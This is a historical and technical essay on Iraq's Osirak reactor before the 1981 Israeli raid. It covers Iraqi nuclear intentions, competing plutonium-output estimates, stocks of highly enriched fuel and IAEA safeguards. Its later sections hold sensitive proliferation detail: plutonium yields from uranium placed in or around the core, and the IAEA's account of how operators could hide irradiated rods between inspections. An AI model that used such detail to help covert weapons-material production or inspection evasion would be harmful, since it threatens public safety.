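The unsuitability may well have been obvious, but Wilson couldn't have learned the designer's motives from the wreckage. He must have inferred Girard's aim or heard about it from someone. He certainly knew the Iraqi nuclear scientists' side of the story, since he wrote the foreword to Jafar's memoir, which also came out in 2005. Reiter records that Imad Khadduri, another Iraqi nuclear scientist, had claimed in 2003 that the reactor was "specifically designed to be unsuitable" for making bomb plutonium. The two claims are so similar that they may have a common source.

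A more serious difficulty for Wilson's account is that Osirak was a copy of France's own Osiris reactor. France already had nuclear weapons and no reason to make its own reactor useless for bombs, so its engineers can hardly have worked out the basic design to thwart Iraq. The fuel does not fit his account either, since an engineer who wanted to keep Iraq from making a bomb would not have chosen fuel that could itself be used in one. Wilson's claim can therefore only be about plutonium.

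More plausibly, France selected the design for Iraq because it made little plutonium. France had offered this reactor after refusing to sell a gas-graphite one. Ordinary water absorbs more neutrons than graphite does, which leaves fewer to turn uranium-238 into plutonium. Reiter makes a similar comparison with Israel's Dimona reactor, which had far more neutrons to spare. Girard may have recommended Osiris for this reason, and Wilson or his informants may have described a sensible choice of model as a special design.

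Calling Osirak a poor source of plutonium only compares it with other reactors. Even a slow producer can make enough for a bomb if its owner has time and nobody intervenes. Time magazine reported in June 1981 that experts had little doubt that the reactor, with modifications, could have produced bomb-grade plutonium. "Unfit for bombs" is therefore too strong a description of the reactor alone, but a reasonable one if it also takes into account the French staff, the fuel supply and the inspectors.

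### Why an oil state wanted so large a reactor

Osirak was not going to generate electricity, so Iraq's oil wealth does not show that the reactor had no peaceful use, as defenders of the raid have often argued. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Strike at Osirak* ranks Iraq's oil reserves sixth in the world and concludes that Saddam really wanted the plutonium in the spent fuel, but that fuel would have contained almost no plutonium.

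It is harder to explain why a country with so much oil wanted to test fuel and train engineers for nuclear power stations. The United Nations experts replied that oil and gas run out and that Iraq was looking for alternatives. They pointed to its growing demand for energy, as it planned aluminium and steel plants, more transport and rural electricity.

They also admitted that data on Iraq's energy plans were "very scanty and difficult to obtain", and relied on indirect evidence. Most of that evidence concerns demand for energy, which Iraq planned to meet by burning more oil and gas. It shows that nuclear power might have been useful one day, but not that Iraq had a serious plan to build it. Without such a plan, the test loop and the training were not preparation for any definite power station.

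The experts argued more convincingly that a research centre has benefits a government could want even if it never built a power station. Tuwaitha employed about 500 scientists, engineers and technicians, and helped universities train nuclear engineers and postgraduates. Such work also improves a country's electronics, computing and materials science, and good facilities keep talented people who might otherwise take jobs abroad. The experts added that such a centre contributes to national pride and a feeling of equality with other countries.

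Pride and training also help explain Osirak's size. Iraq was buying a less powerful copy of a reactor that France itself used. A smaller reactor would have been cheaper, but it would have had a lower neutron flux and less prestige.

None of this explains why Iraq had earlier tried to buy a gas-graphite reactor together with a reprocessing plant, or why it stocked uranium that no reactor at Tuwaitha could burn. Iraq was fairly open about some of that uranium. According to the IAEA, Iraq and the supplier states had notified the agency of the yellowcake, and after the raid Iraq invited inspectors to see it, although safeguards did not yet apply to it. But Iraq could have declared the yellowcake while keeping its options for using it open, since notification only establishes that material exists.

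The argument about training can also support the opposing case. Kastler, who thought Iraq could not put the French deliveries to military use, also warned that a reactor lets the country that buys it develop its technology and scientific staff. Engineers who had learned to fabricate fuel and handle irradiated uranium for a power program would have had much of the experience they needed for a weapons program if Saddam later ordered one.

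## The case that Iraq wanted an option but had no organised program

Engineers who had learned to handle irradiated uranium could have helped a weapons program only if Iraq set one up. The middle position in the dispute is that it had not done so by June 1981. On this view, Saddam Hussein wanted a bomb and Iraq was collecting technology that might one day help to make one, but no group in Iraq had the direction, money and staff to build it.

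Braut-Hegghammer makes this case most fully in her 2011 article and her 2016 book *Unclear Physics*, which compares the nuclear programs of Iraq and Libya.

### Braut-Hegghammer's evidence

Before the American-led invasion of 2003, scholars of Saddam's regime relied heavily on published sources and the occasional memoir or defector's account, as FPRI notes. Afterwards they could study captured records and question the people who had run the nuclear work. Braut-Hegghammer interviewed Jafar Dhia Jafar and other Iraqi scientists, according to Bennett Ramberg, a former State Department official, in the Arms Control Association's *Osirak and Its Lessons for Iran Policy*. Her book also draws on archives, fieldwork across the Middle East and interviews with decision-makers, according to *Unclear Physics*, the Wilson Center's notice for a seminar on the book.

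These sources are useful for judging whether Iraq had an organised program, because a scientist knows whether he had a budget, a staff and a goal. He knows less about Saddam's plans, and he may prefer to say that Iraq's weapons work began with an Israeli attack rather than with his own earlier choices.

She concluded from the scientists' accounts that Iraq's nuclear effort was in a state of "drift" on the eve of the raid, and called the pursuit of a weapons capability "both directionless and disorganized". In the passages Ramberg quotes, she argues that a weapons effort would have needed larger facilities outside international safeguards, steadier political direction and basic organisational resources. Political interest in a weapons option was "inconsistent at best", as quoted in The National Interest, and Saddam had not secured a budget.

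In *Why Saddam and Gaddafi Failed to get the Bomb*, Braut-Hegghammer (2016) explains how a dictatorship could be so disorganised. A ruler who concentrates power weakens the state institutions that would otherwise plan, carry out and review a complicated technical project. Saddam knew nothing about nuclear science, and his scientists told him only what they chose to. They usually ran the work without him. They did not always know what they were supposed to do, and some joked that they were doing "unclear physics".

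The explanation is plausible, but her most detailed Iraqi examples in that article come from the 1980s, after the covert program had begun. They show how the effort could have drifted in the 1970s but don't establish that it did. Her case for the earlier period depends more on the interviews.

In her account, the raid gave scientists who favoured a bomb an opportunity to persuade Saddam. He had to respond to Israel's violation of Iraq's sovereignty, and the attack drew his wandering attention back to nuclear weapons. She calls the raid's effects mixed because it also forced Iraq onto a slower and more difficult technical route.

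### How much organisation makes a program

In her best-known sentence, Braut-Hegghammer writes that the raid triggered a covert program "that did not previously exist". This could mean that Iraq had no weapons program before the raid, or only that it had no covert one, which would leave room for a weapons effort inside the declared facilities at Tuwaitha. Fields leaves out the word "covert" when he quotes the sentence in his article for USC Dornsife, so only the first reading remains. Her remarks about the missing budget and organisation suggest that he understood her correctly. Fields describes Iraq's desire for a bomb as "more aspirational than operational".

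Not all critics of the raid share her view of Iraq's nuclear work before it. RealClearWorld's *The New Conventional Wisdom on Osirak?* (2012) groups her with Richard Wilson, Dan Reiter and the Columbia University political scientist Richard Betts. All four doubt that the raid delayed an Iraqi bomb, but Wilson thought the earlier work was peaceful, while Reiter writes that Iraq already had a weapons program and planned to use plutonium from Osirak.

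Reiter also reports that in December 1979 Saddam directly ordered his nuclear scientists to build a weapon, in defiance of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. If so, Iraq already had the political order for a weapons program eighteen months before the raid, which is awkward for the thesis that it had no organised program.

The thesis that Iraq had no organised program can still hold if Saddam gave the order but no budget or staff followed. Braut-Hegghammer's account of the regime makes that believable, and so does the regime's treatment of its own experts. It arrested two senior nuclear scientists, one of them Jafar, in 1979 and 1980, according to the Arms Control Association, and the war with Iran then drained its resources. But if Saddam gave the order, "no program" means only that officials had not yet carried it out, which a neighbouring state would find much less reassuring than if he had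 never given it.

### What American officials thought before the raid

American officials had reached something close to the middle position by 1980, without any of this later evidence. In July 1979, US diplomats raised Iraq's nuclear aims with Italy and asked what Italy was supplying. The Italian government replied that all of it complied with the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the London agreements, export rules negotiated by supplier states, according to the archive description of its *Report on the Italian "nuclear supplies" to Iraq* (1979). That reply covered the legality of the sales but not Iraq's reasons for wanting the equipment, and a state could build up much of a weapons option through lawful purchases.

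According to the National Security Archive's introduction, reposted by Shafaq News (2021), State Department officials worried that the French and Italian sales could help Iraq develop ways to produce bomb material, whatever Iraq intended. They thought Italy had gone far in supplying plutonium technology, and they had trouble getting answers from the Italian government. In late 1980, the United States took the position with Italy that some of these purchases exceeded Iraq's foreseeable peaceful needs and that Iraq had planned its program to give itself a future nuclear explosives option.

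By the end of that year, US intelligence also believed that Iraq might have received some plutonium from Italy. The amount is unclear, and a small quantity would have been more useful for learning the chemistry than for making a bomb.

France took "preventive measures" to block an Iraqi weapons capability without telling Iraq, according to the National Security Archive's *CIA and U.S. diplomats warned in 1979-1980 that Israel might attack* (2021). French officials did tell Washington about them. The measures show that France feared what Iraq might do, but not that it had found a weapons program.

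A finding about an option can easily turn into one about a program, as happened with a CIA memorandum of October 1979. The analysts found that Iraq had decided on an option, but an archive summary of the memorandum says they concluded that the regime was "covertly seeking a weapons capability". The summary mentions the lack of hard evidence, but it makes Iraq's effort sound more purposeful and more secret than the memorandum did.

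### The CIA assessment of June 1983

Two years after the raid, the CIA's *The Iraqi Nuclear Program* said that the loss of Osirak had closed off Iraq's quickest routes to bomb material but probably had not changed its long-range ambitions. It judged that Iraq's effort had still been at a "rudimentary stage" in the months before the attack. It based this on the amount of equipment Iraq was buying abroad, and noted that Pakistan was much further ahead. This agrees with Braut-Hegghammer's account, but it does not rule out a weapons program at an early stage.

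The analysts listed several signs that Iraq was interested in weapons. It had tried to buy very pure calcium metal from a Swiss firm. Calcium can turn compounds of uranium or plutonium into metal, which can be used as reactor fuel or as the explosive part of a bomb. Iraq had also looked into powerful Japanese computers, lasers that might enrich uranium, and a medium-range ballistic missile.

All of these could have had other uses. Iraq's interest in obtaining bomb material secretly, including on the black market, is harder to explain as peaceful. In 1979 swindlers offered Iraq uranium at a price that suggested it was highly enriched. The analysts thought Iraq might have acquired some uranium this way, but none that it could use in a weapon.

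They knew of no Iraqi group designing a weapon and saw no active effort to develop one. They thought Iraq might have a workable design on paper within a few years with foreign help, but could not produce the material for a weapon before the 1990s without significant new help. They therefore concluded that Iraq had "no identifiable nuclear weapon program".

By then, however, Iraq did have an organised program. The passage in RealClearWorld dates its start to September 1981, twenty-one months before the assessment. The analysts had noticed that Iraq was paying more attention to secrecy, but they expected it to seek plutonium. They thought only a rebuilt Osirak, another research reactor, or a production or power reactor had any chance of success by the early 1990s. They doubted that laser enrichment would yield bomb material in the foreseeable future, but Iraq had turned to other methods of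 enriching uranium.

The Belfer Center's *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure* warns that attacking a nuclear program can drive it underground and create a false sense of security. The 1983 assessment looks like an example, since its judgment of Iraq still rested largely on the country's ability to replace the lost reactor.

### How much the CIA's failure matters

A report that analysts found no program is strong evidence that none existed only if they would probably have found one. Suppose, for illustration, that analysts miss a hidden program seven times in ten and never report one that isn't there. When they find nothing, the odds that there is no program rise by a factor of 1/0.7, or about 1.4. If they missed only one in ten, the odds would rise by a factor of ten. After 1983, it is difficult to argue that the CIA's chance of missing a covert Iraqi program was low.

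The agency's earlier judgement is a little stronger. In 1979 Iraq's main nuclear work was at a known site and depended on French and Italian suppliers whom American diplomats were questioning. A weapons effort there would have been easier to notice than a secret one set up after the raid.

American intelligence is also of limited use in settling what existed before the raid. Analysts completed the memorandum in October 1979, two months before Saddam reportedly ordered a weapon built. According to the introduction reposted by Shafaq News, the released American record lacks intelligence analyses of Iraq's nuclear intentions from 1980 and 1981, when the order, if Saddam gave it, would have been taking effect. The CIA's remark about a "rudimentary stage" does concern early 1981, but its analysts made it in hindsight.

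This gap weakens any argument that treats the CIA's failure to see a program as evidence that Iraq had none. It weakens Braut-Hegghammer's argument less, because she relies on people who worked inside the Iraqi nuclear establishment. She agrees that outsiders can overlook a growing nuclear threat, and gives Iraq as her example.

### The same facts on each side

Supporters and critics of the raid accept many of the same facts. Iraq's purchases, from which Israel inferred a bomb project, are also consistent with a state buying whatever it might need later, without a plan for using it. Iraq's acceptance of safeguards at Tuwaitha could have been camouflage, as Israel's ministers implied, or a sign that no weapons work was happening there.

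The captured records have not ended the disagreement. Brands and Palkki's *Saddam, Israel, and the Bomb* (2011) argues that Saddam wanted nuclear weapons mainly so that he could fight a conventional war against Israel without fear of an Israeli nuclear attack. The Jerusalem Center for Security and Foreign Affairs' *Lessons for Israel from Captured Iraqi Nuclear Documents* emphasises their finding that he spoke of nuclear weapons as a key part of Iraqi strategy from 1978 until the raid. This is strong evidence that Saddam wanted nuclear weapons, and it makes it very hard to believe that Iraq wanted only research.

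At a private meeting in March 1979, Saddam proposed asking the Soviet Union for a single weapon, according to an FPRI article by Hal Brands. This shows that he wanted a bomb, but it is weaker evidence of a program. He would have had less reason to ask if he expected his own scientists to deliver a bomb soon, though he might have wanted a foreign weapon while he waited. Brands thinks the Iraqi records make the case for preventive action better than Israeli officials could have done at the time. That view is compatible with Braut-Hegghammer's that Iraq had no organised program for Israel to destroy.

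### Whether Israel was wrong or only early

If Iraq's leaders meant to decide later whether to build weapons, a defender of the raid can say that Israel acted before they decided. That defence works only if Saddam would eventually have ordered a weapons program and Osirak would have been important to it.

There is good reason to think Saddam would have ordered a weapons program even without the attack. He wanted a bomb and set up a program within about three months of the attack. Braut-Hegghammer regards the attack as the trigger, but if one shock and a few persuasive scientists were enough, another shock might have had the same effect, and Iraq was already fighting a major war with Iran. The speed of the decision suggests that Saddam was closer to making it in 1981 than the word "drift" implies.

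It is much less likely that a program would have depended on Osirak. If Braut-Hegghammer is right that a serious effort needed facilities outside safeguards, a reactor with inspectors and French staff was a poor place for it. CIA analysts had also expected Iraq to favour covert work over misusing its declared reactors. Ramberg, in his Arms Control Association article, calls the reactor the foundation for "an illusion that misled Iraq and Israel". If Ramberg is right, Israel understood what Saddam wanted, but both wrongly believed he could get it through Osirak.

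On this evidence, Israel anticipated a weapons program that Saddam had not yet started, and was probably wrong to see Osirak as part of one. The reactor could still have helped a later program indirectly, by giving Iraqi engineers experience and keeping them together. But much of that benefit lay in the people rather than the reactor, and the raid left Iraq with the scientists who, in Braut-Hegghammer's account, later persuaded Saddam to start a weapons program.

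## How much bomb material the reactor could have made

Published estimates of how much plutonium Osirak could have made in a year range from about 0.3 to 25 kilograms. Most of this range comes from different assumptions about how Iraq would have used the reactor, and little from the reactor's physics. People who quote an estimate often leave out the assumptions behind it.

### Plutonium or the fuel itself

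Iraq could have obtained bomb material from Osirak either by taking the highly enriched uranium out of the fuel or by using the reactor to make plutonium from added uranium. Hans Gruemm, the IAEA's deputy director-general for safeguards, explained both routes in *Safeguards and Tamuz* (1981), and his department had to plan for both.

Iraq could not have used the same fuel both in a bomb and to make plutonium. According to the IAEA's briefing paper, attached to the United Nations study, taking enough fuel for a bomb would have meant removing all or most of the core, and a reactor without fuel makes no plutonium. Running the reactor to make plutonium would have steadily burned up the uranium-235 in the fuel. The same paper says that Osirak would have consumed more bomb material, in the form of highly enriched uranium, than it produced as plutonium.

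A reactor splits about one gram of uranium-235 per day for each megawatt of heat it produces, so by a rough calculation Osirak would have split about 15 kilograms in a year of continuous running at 40 megawatts. That is 60% of the IAEA's significant quantity for HEU. If the reactor made 2 kilograms of plutonium in the same year, Iraq would have gained a quarter of a significant quantity of plutonium. The reactor would have had to make about 5 kilograms a year to produce as many bombs' worth of plutonium as it burned in uranium.

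Even so, the plutonium route would have had a purpose, because France expected Iraq to burn the fuel it supplied, while plutonium made in secret would not have appeared in any inventory. But Iraq could have made plutonium only as long as France kept delivering fuel.

### The published estimates

Reiter collected most of the figures in 2005. Three of them, attributed to Iraqi, French and Israeli sources, come from *Iraq's Programs to Make Highly Enriched Uranium and Plutonium for Nuclear Weapons* (Albright 1997). David Albright took part in the inspections of Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. *Iraq's Reconstitution of Its Nuclear Weapons Program* (Albright and Hamza 1998), which he wrote with Khidhir Hamza, a former Iraqi nuclear official, gives a second, higher Iraqi figure of 5 to 7 kilograms. The highest estimate is from Jeremy Tamsett, who defended the raid in a 2004 article that Reiter set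 out to rebut.

The last column is 8 kilograms, the significant quantity for plutonium, divided by the yearly output. Where an author gave only a time, the output is calculated from that time.

| Who made the estimate, and when | Plutonium a year | Assumptions | Years to 8 kg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Congressional Research Service, 1981, cited by Reiter | 0.3–0.8 kg | Most likely circumstances; Iraq evades all inspections | 10–30 |
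| CIA, June 1983, in *The Iraqi Nuclear Program* | About 1 kg | Uranium in vacant core positions; constant full power | 8 |
| Iraqi scientists, late 1979, cited by Albright | 2 kg at most | None reported | 4 |
| IAEA briefing paper, December 1981, in the United Nations study | Up to 2 kg | Uranium inside the core; 40 megawatts; realistic running time | 4 |
| IAEA official, 1983, cited by Reiter | 2 kg | Iraq evades inspections | 4 |
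| French, unofficial and undated, cited by Albright | About 4 kg | None reported | 2 |
| Iraqi teams, before the raid, according to Albright and Hamza | 5–7 kg | Depends on the placing of the uranium and the frequency of visits | 1.1–1.6 |
| Israeli, undated, cited by Albright | About 8 kg | None reported | 1 |
| Gruemm, December 1981 | 8–16 kg | Best arrangement, in and around the core; several core loads of fuel | 0.5–1 |
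| CIA, June 1983, in *The Iraqi Nuclear Program* | Up to 10 kg | Uranium around the core | 0.8 |
| Tamsett, 2004, cited by Reiter | 25 kg | None reported | 0.3 |

Israel's ministers expected the reactor to start between July and September 1981. At 1 kilogram of plutonium a year, Iraq would then have needed eight years, until about 1989, to make the 8 kilograms for one bomb. It would have needed four years at 2 kilograms a year (until about 1985), two years at 4 kilograms (about 1983) and one year at 8 kilograms (about 1982).

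Feldman and two newspapers gave 1985 as the date for an Iraqi bomb. That date did not require a high estimate of the reactor's output, because 2 kilograms a year would have provided enough plutonium by then. The French agreement to supervise Osirak was to end in 1989. If the CIA's lower figure is right, Iraq would have had only about one bomb's worth of plutonium by the time the French were free to leave.

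The 8-kilogram figure is a convention that the IAEA chose to allow for losses in processing, and a skilled designer can manage with less. Reiter gives 5 kilograms for the most sophisticated designs, which Iraq may not have been able to build. Using 5 kilograms would shorten all the times by three-eighths, so 8 years would become 5 and 4 years would become two and a half. The threshold therefore affects the estimates much less than the assumed yearly output does.

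### Why the estimates differ

The position of the added uranium makes the largest difference. CIA analysts estimated that the reactor could make 1 kilogram of plutonium a year if Iraq put uranium only in the core's vacant positions, and up to 10 if it also built a blanket of uranium around the core. Both estimates are for the same reactor and appear on the same page, so the tenfold gap cannot come from better information or a different view of Iraq. Many neutrons escape from a small core, and a blanket would catch neutrons that the water and the reactor's structure would otherwise absorb.

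The IAEA published a similar pair of figures in December 1981. Its briefing paper gave up to 2 kilograms of plutonium for uranium placed inside the core, while Gruemm gave one or two significant quantities, or 8 to 16 kilograms, for the best possible arrangement. According to Reiter, Nakdimon reported Gruemm's figure as one or two bombs a year but left out his conditions, which were an abnormal amount of fuel and substantial changes to the reactor. Gruemm thought that France and the inspectors would notice both.

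Israel's estimate of 8 kilograms is reasonable for a reactor that Iraq had visibly rebuilt to make plutonium, but far too high for one that still looked like a research reactor. The figure is at the lower end of Gruemm's range and below the CIA's figure for a blanket, but it is four times the IAEA's estimate for the core alone.

The assumed power matters less. Plutonium output rises roughly in line with power, so assuming 70 megawatts instead of 40 would raise an estimate of 2 kilograms to 3.5, which is close to the French estimate but short of the Israeli one.

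Running time also affects output. A materials-testing reactor stops regularly so that staff can change fuel and experiments, and a reactor that ran for 240 days a year would make about a third less than one that never stopped. The CIA assumed constant running at full power, while the IAEA assumed a "reasonably attainable" operating time. Yet the CIA's figure for the core alone is only half the IAEA's, so the CIA must have made some other assumption that lowered its estimate, perhaps that less uranium would fit in the core. The IAEA added that if Iraq had to take the uranium out before each inspection and put it back afterwards, the lost time would reduce output to below 2 kilograms.

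The Congressional Research Service's estimate, the lowest, amounts to between a quarter and four-fifths of a kilogram a year. It looks less extreme given that the CIA's 1 kilogram would fall to the same range if the reactor ran for between a quarter and four-fifths of the time. The service was estimating what would probably happen, while the CIA was estimating what would happen if nothing interrupted the reactor.

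### How much depended on French fuel

All the figures for a full year assume that France would have kept supplying fuel, but sources disagree about how much the reactor would have needed in normal use. According to the IAEA's briefing paper, making plutonium in the core would have used three or four loads a year, far more than normal research. The CIA treated three or four loads as normal and six as a sign of misuse, while the Congressional Research Service expected five or six in ordinary use.

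This disagreement weakens the argument that France would have spotted the misuse from the reactor's fuel orders alone, since France first had to know what a normal order was. French engineers presumably knew, because they ran the original reactor. But an outsider could not have reliably told a normal order from a suspicious one using these published figures.

By any of these estimates, one load of fuel would not have lasted long. If Osirak used three to six loads a year, the single load that France had delivered by June 1981 would have run it for two to four months. At 2 kilograms of plutonium a year, Iraq would have made 0.3 to 0.7 kilograms in that time. Even at the CIA's estimate of 10 kilograms a year, it would have made at most about 3.3 kilograms. Iraq therefore could not have made enough plutonium for a bomb by expelling the French and running the reactor on the fuel it already had.

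### The two Iraqi figures and the highest estimate

The two Iraqi figures are hard to reconcile. After the Gulf War, Iraq told inspectors that its scientists had calculated in the second half of 1979 that the reactor could make at most 2 kilograms of plutonium a year. Albright and Hamza say that Iraqi teams "conservatively" expected 5 to 7 kilograms. Both sources had reasons to skew the number. The Iraqi government gained from a low figure because it still denied that it had meant to make plutonium in secret. Hamza says that he wrote the original plan for acquiring plutonium, and a higher figure made his plan look better.

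The lower figure has more support. The IAEA reached it independently from the reactor's design information. Reiter reports that Hamza himself backed away from high estimates in a 2003 interview, saying the reactor could have made "much less" than a bomb's worth a year. Mahdi Obeidi, another senior Iraqi nuclear scientist, also doubted that it could make bomb material quickly and wrote of "a mismatch between idea and reality". The higher figure may still be a genuine Iraqi calculation for a different arrangement of the uranium, since Albright and Hamza say that the output depended on where the operators put it.

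Tamsett's figure of 25 kilograms is too high for a 40-megawatt reactor. A uranium-235 nucleus releases about 2.4 neutrons on average when it splits. One of them must split another nucleus to keep the reaction going, and uranium-235 absorbs a little under 0.2 more without splitting. That leaves at most about 1.25 neutrons to make plutonium, assuming the water and metal in the reactor absorb none. Osirak would have split about 15 kilograms of uranium-235 in a full year, so it could have made at most about 20 kilograms of plutonium in that time.

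At 70 megawatts the limit would be about 34 kilograms, so 25 kilograms would no longer be impossible. But to reach 25, the added uranium would have had to absorb nearly three-quarters of the spare neutrons, and the reactor was full of ordinary water, which also absorbs neutrons readily. Reiter thought Tamsett's figure was much too high because the other estimates were lower, and the neutron count supports his conclusion. The top of Gruemm's range, 16 kilograms, is also doubtful at 40 megawatts because it is about four-fifths of the theoretical limit.

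The best-supported estimate is that, without visible alterations, the reactor could have made 1 to 2 kilograms of plutonium a year. The CIA and the IAEA both explained how they reached their figures, and neither had an interest in making the raid look necessary. The IAEA had a reason to give a low figure, because it had its own reputation to defend, but its figure is higher than the CIA's.

### The uranium that France had delivered

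Using the fuel itself would have been a shorter path to a bomb than making bomb material in the reactor. Iraq would have needed only enough fuel and a way to extract the uranium from it.

By June 1981, France had sent Iraq about 12.5 kilograms of uranium, of which 93%, or 11.6 kilograms, was uranium-235. That is 46% of the 25 kilograms the IAEA counts as enough for a bomb. Gruemm concluded that Iraq could not have made a nuclear explosive from the fuel then in the country, and by the IAEA's measure he was right.

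According to *The Iraqi Nuclear Program*, each of the two French reactors was to have about 12 kilograms of fuel, so France had delivered only one of the two loads. Just one more load would have brought the total to about 23 kilograms of uranium-235, slightly short of the threshold, and a third would have taken it well past. The American forecast in 1979 that Iraq might have a bomb by 1981 was based on France supplying a load for each reactor. It was out of date by the time of the raid because the second load had not arrived.

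Iraq also had Soviet fuel. The United Nations experts reported about 15 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 80% for the old Soviet reactor, or up to 12 kilograms of uranium-235. With the French fuel, the total would have been almost 24 kilograms. Estimates that count only the French delivery therefore understate how close Iraq was to having enough HEU for a bomb, although some of the Soviet fuel was in use and Iraq would have had to shut down the reactor to remove it.

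Iraq eventually tried to use both stocks. In August 1990, after it invaded Kuwait, its leaders ordered scientists to take the HEU from the safeguarded fuel and build a weapon within six months, according to Albright. The scientists planned to enrich the Soviet uranium further and combine it with the French uranium, Reiter writes. They were several months behind schedule when American-led bombing stopped them in January 1991.

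This shows that the French fuel was a real danger, as Israel had said, but Israel's attack on the reactor had left that fuel intact.

### The Caramel dispute

France had tried to remove this danger before it delivered any fuel, by offering Iraq a fuel called Caramel instead of the HEU. Caramel was enriched to only about 7%, so it could run the reactor but could not serve as the core of a bomb. Iraq refused it, and France kept to the original terms, largely because Caramel was not yet commercially available, according to Reiter.

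The question came up again after the raid, when Iraq wanted a replacement reactor. In December 1981 the French ambassador in Baghdad told British diplomats that the talks were slow because Iraq seemed unsure what it wanted, including which type of fuel. Nonproarchive's *Pages 28-29 from FCO 84179* (2023) summarises their telegram. By that month France had decided to insist on low-enriched fuel, and it soon announced that a rebuilt reactor would get only Caramel.

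It is uncertain whether France would have done the same without the raid. Reiter thinks it might have, because François Mitterrand, who became president in May 1981, wanted tighter controls on nuclear exports. Reiter also argues that a government interested mainly in money would have rebuilt Osirak, since Saudi Arabia had offered to help pay, and France never did. But rebuilding a reactor that Israel might bomb again was much less attractive than continuing to supply one that worked, so France's failure to rebuild does not prove that it would have risked a valuable contract.

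If France had supplied only Caramel from 1981 on, Iraq could not have built up a stock of fresh HEU. It would still have had the Soviet fuel and, unless France took it back, the first French load.

Using Caramel fuel would have changed the plutonium estimates less. CIA analysts expected France to insist on lower-enriched fuel for a rebuilt Osirak, and their figures of 1 and 10 kilograms took that into account. The other estimates are for a reactor running on HEU and would need some adjustment, but the CIA's figures suggest that the reactor could still have made plutonium for a bomb with Caramel.

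Reiter goes further and says that Caramel was less suited to making plutonium, which is only partly right. Osirak's original fuel would have made almost no plutonium, whereas Caramel is mostly uranium-238 and would have made some in normal use. That plutonium would have been inside French fuel elements that inspectors counted. Caramel's uranium-238 would also have absorbed neutrons that could otherwise have reached any uranium Iraq had added, which may be what Reiter had in mind.

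### From material to a bomb

These figures describe what the reactor could have produced. To get usable plutonium, Iraq would have had to make a large number of uranium assemblies, irradiate them and separate the plutonium, as the CIA noted. Albright and Hamza describe the Italian radiochemical laboratory as suitable for laboratory research on separation, which is far short of what it would take to process several kilograms a year. According to Reiter, Obeidi reported in 2004 that the reactor itself would eventually have needed repairs costing about $25 million because of flaws in its aluminium pipes.

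Estimates of the time to a bomb often leave out these steps. In JTA's *Experts Agree Iraq Could Have Made A-bomb in Three Years* (1981), two nuclear experts agreed that Iraq could have made a bomb within three years of the raid but disagreed about its technological capability. If they meant a bomb made with plutonium from Osirak, the reactor would have had to produce nearly 2.7 kilograms a year from the start, and even that rate allows no time for extracting the plutonium.

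Iraq would also have needed a weapon to put the material in. Engineers can design one while a reactor is running, so the time to a bomb depends on whichever job takes longer. If Osirak made 8 kilograms of plutonium a year, the weapon would probably have taken longer, and making plutonium faster would not have brought the bomb closer. At 1 kilogram a year, producing the plutonium might have taken longer.

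Reiter argues that even under the most generous assumptions about the reactor, unsolved design problems would have kept Iraq from having a working bomb until some years after the Gulf War. The emergency project of 1990 partly supports this. Iraq then had almost enough highly enriched uranium for a bomb, but Albright and Hamza write that its scientists could not make full use of the fuel because they had not yet managed to build a nuclear explosive.

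## Whether inspectors and French technicians would have noticed

If Osirak could make only 1 to 2 kilograms of plutonium a year without visible alterations, Iraq would have needed four to eight years to collect enough for one bomb. During that time, Iraq would have had to deceive both the IAEA inspectors who visited the reactor and the French technicians who worked there. If either group had reported the plutonium production, France could have stopped sending fuel.

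### What the inspectors could look at

Iraq concluded its safeguards agreement with the IAEA in 1972. According to the agency's December 1981 briefing paper, which is attached to the United Nations study, Iraq had to record and report its enriched uranium, natural uranium and plutonium, and almost every movement of them. It also had to describe a building to the agency before bringing any of this material into it. Inspectors then compared the records with what they found. Herbert Kouts, who headed the nuclear energy department at Brookhaven National Laboratory, told the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations that this resembled auditing.

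The agency aimed to detect the loss of one significant quantity in good time and left other governments to judge a country's intentions. Gruemm compared his inspectors to airport security guards, who must treat every passenger as a possible carrier of weapons, no matter how well dressed.

The system had a large gap, because inspectors visited only declared sites. They had to report any undeclared material they came across, but they could not search the rest of Iraq for it. Kouts told the senators that a country could certainly get around the agency's methods and develop weapons in secret. According to a 1992 article in the IAEA's *Bulletin*, the agency had known only what it learned about Iraq from inspecting Tuwaitha twice a year. By the time the article appeared, inspectors had found covert weapons sites elsewhere in the country.

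This gap mattered less for plutonium than for enriched uranium. Iraq could have made uranium rods in one secret workshop and extracted the plutonium in another, but the rods had to go into a reactor in between, and Osirak was the only powerful one Iraq had. Inspectors watching Osirak could therefore catch a plutonium project even if they knew nothing about its other stages. Enriching uranium needed no reactor, so even perfect supervision of Osirak would not have revealed a secret enrichment plant.

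### How the IAEA expected to catch Iraq

The IAEA considered two ways of cheating, and stealing fuel was the easier one to detect. Inspectors counted the French fuel elements when they arrived in June 1980 and measured their enrichment. In the reactor, the elements would have stood in clear water, where anyone could count them from above. Used fuel gives off a blue Cherenkov glow in water, which a dummy element would lack. Removing enough fuel for a bomb would also have shut the reactor down.

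The other way was to make plutonium by putting natural uranium into the core. The agency started to study this in April 1980, after Iraq had acquired natural uranium, and finished in September, nine months before the raid. In the briefing paper it described what the operators would have had to do:

1. After an inspection, rearrange most or all of the 35 or so fuel elements and insert about 20 rods of natural uranium, each about a metre long and weighing up to 20 kilograms.
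2. Before the next inspection, lift out the rods, which would by then be intensely radioactive, and hide them in heavily shielded containers.
3. Put the fuel elements back in their normal positions and falsify the operating records.

With monthly inspections, the operators would have had to do this twelve times a year. The agency estimated that enough plutonium for one bomb would take about 500 rods, or 1,000 movements in and out of the pool. It added 200 movements for replacing about 100 used fuel elements.

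The estimate of 100 replacements seems too low. The agency also said that the operators would have to replace the whole core three or four times a year, which is 105 to 140 elements. At 2 kilograms of plutonium a year, the project would last four years and require 420 to 560 replacements. The total would then be about 2,000 movements, or nine or ten a week.

Staff at a research reactor regularly insert and remove capsules, so ten movements a week might not look strange. This makes the number of movements weaker evidence than the agency suggested. The rods would have been harder to explain, because they looked quite different from ordinary capsules and the operators would have had to move them in bursts just before and after each inspection.

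A blanket of uranium around the core would have made plutonium faster but would have been much easier to notice. Kouts estimated that the blanket might give off as much as a tenth of the reactor's heat, so it would need a cooling system that inspectors would very likely see. Reiter notes that CIA analysts also thought Iraq would have difficulty building a blanket without the IAEA or the French detecting it.

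Inspectors could have missed the first rod and still exposed the work later. At 2 kilograms a year, Iraq would have made about 170 grams of plutonium between monthly inspections, or 2% of a significant quantity. Over four years there would have been 48 inspections. If each had an independent one-in-ten chance of exposing the work, the chance that at least one would succeed would be 1 − 0.9⁴⁸, or more than 99%. The true chance would be lower, because a trick that fooled the inspectors once might fool them again.

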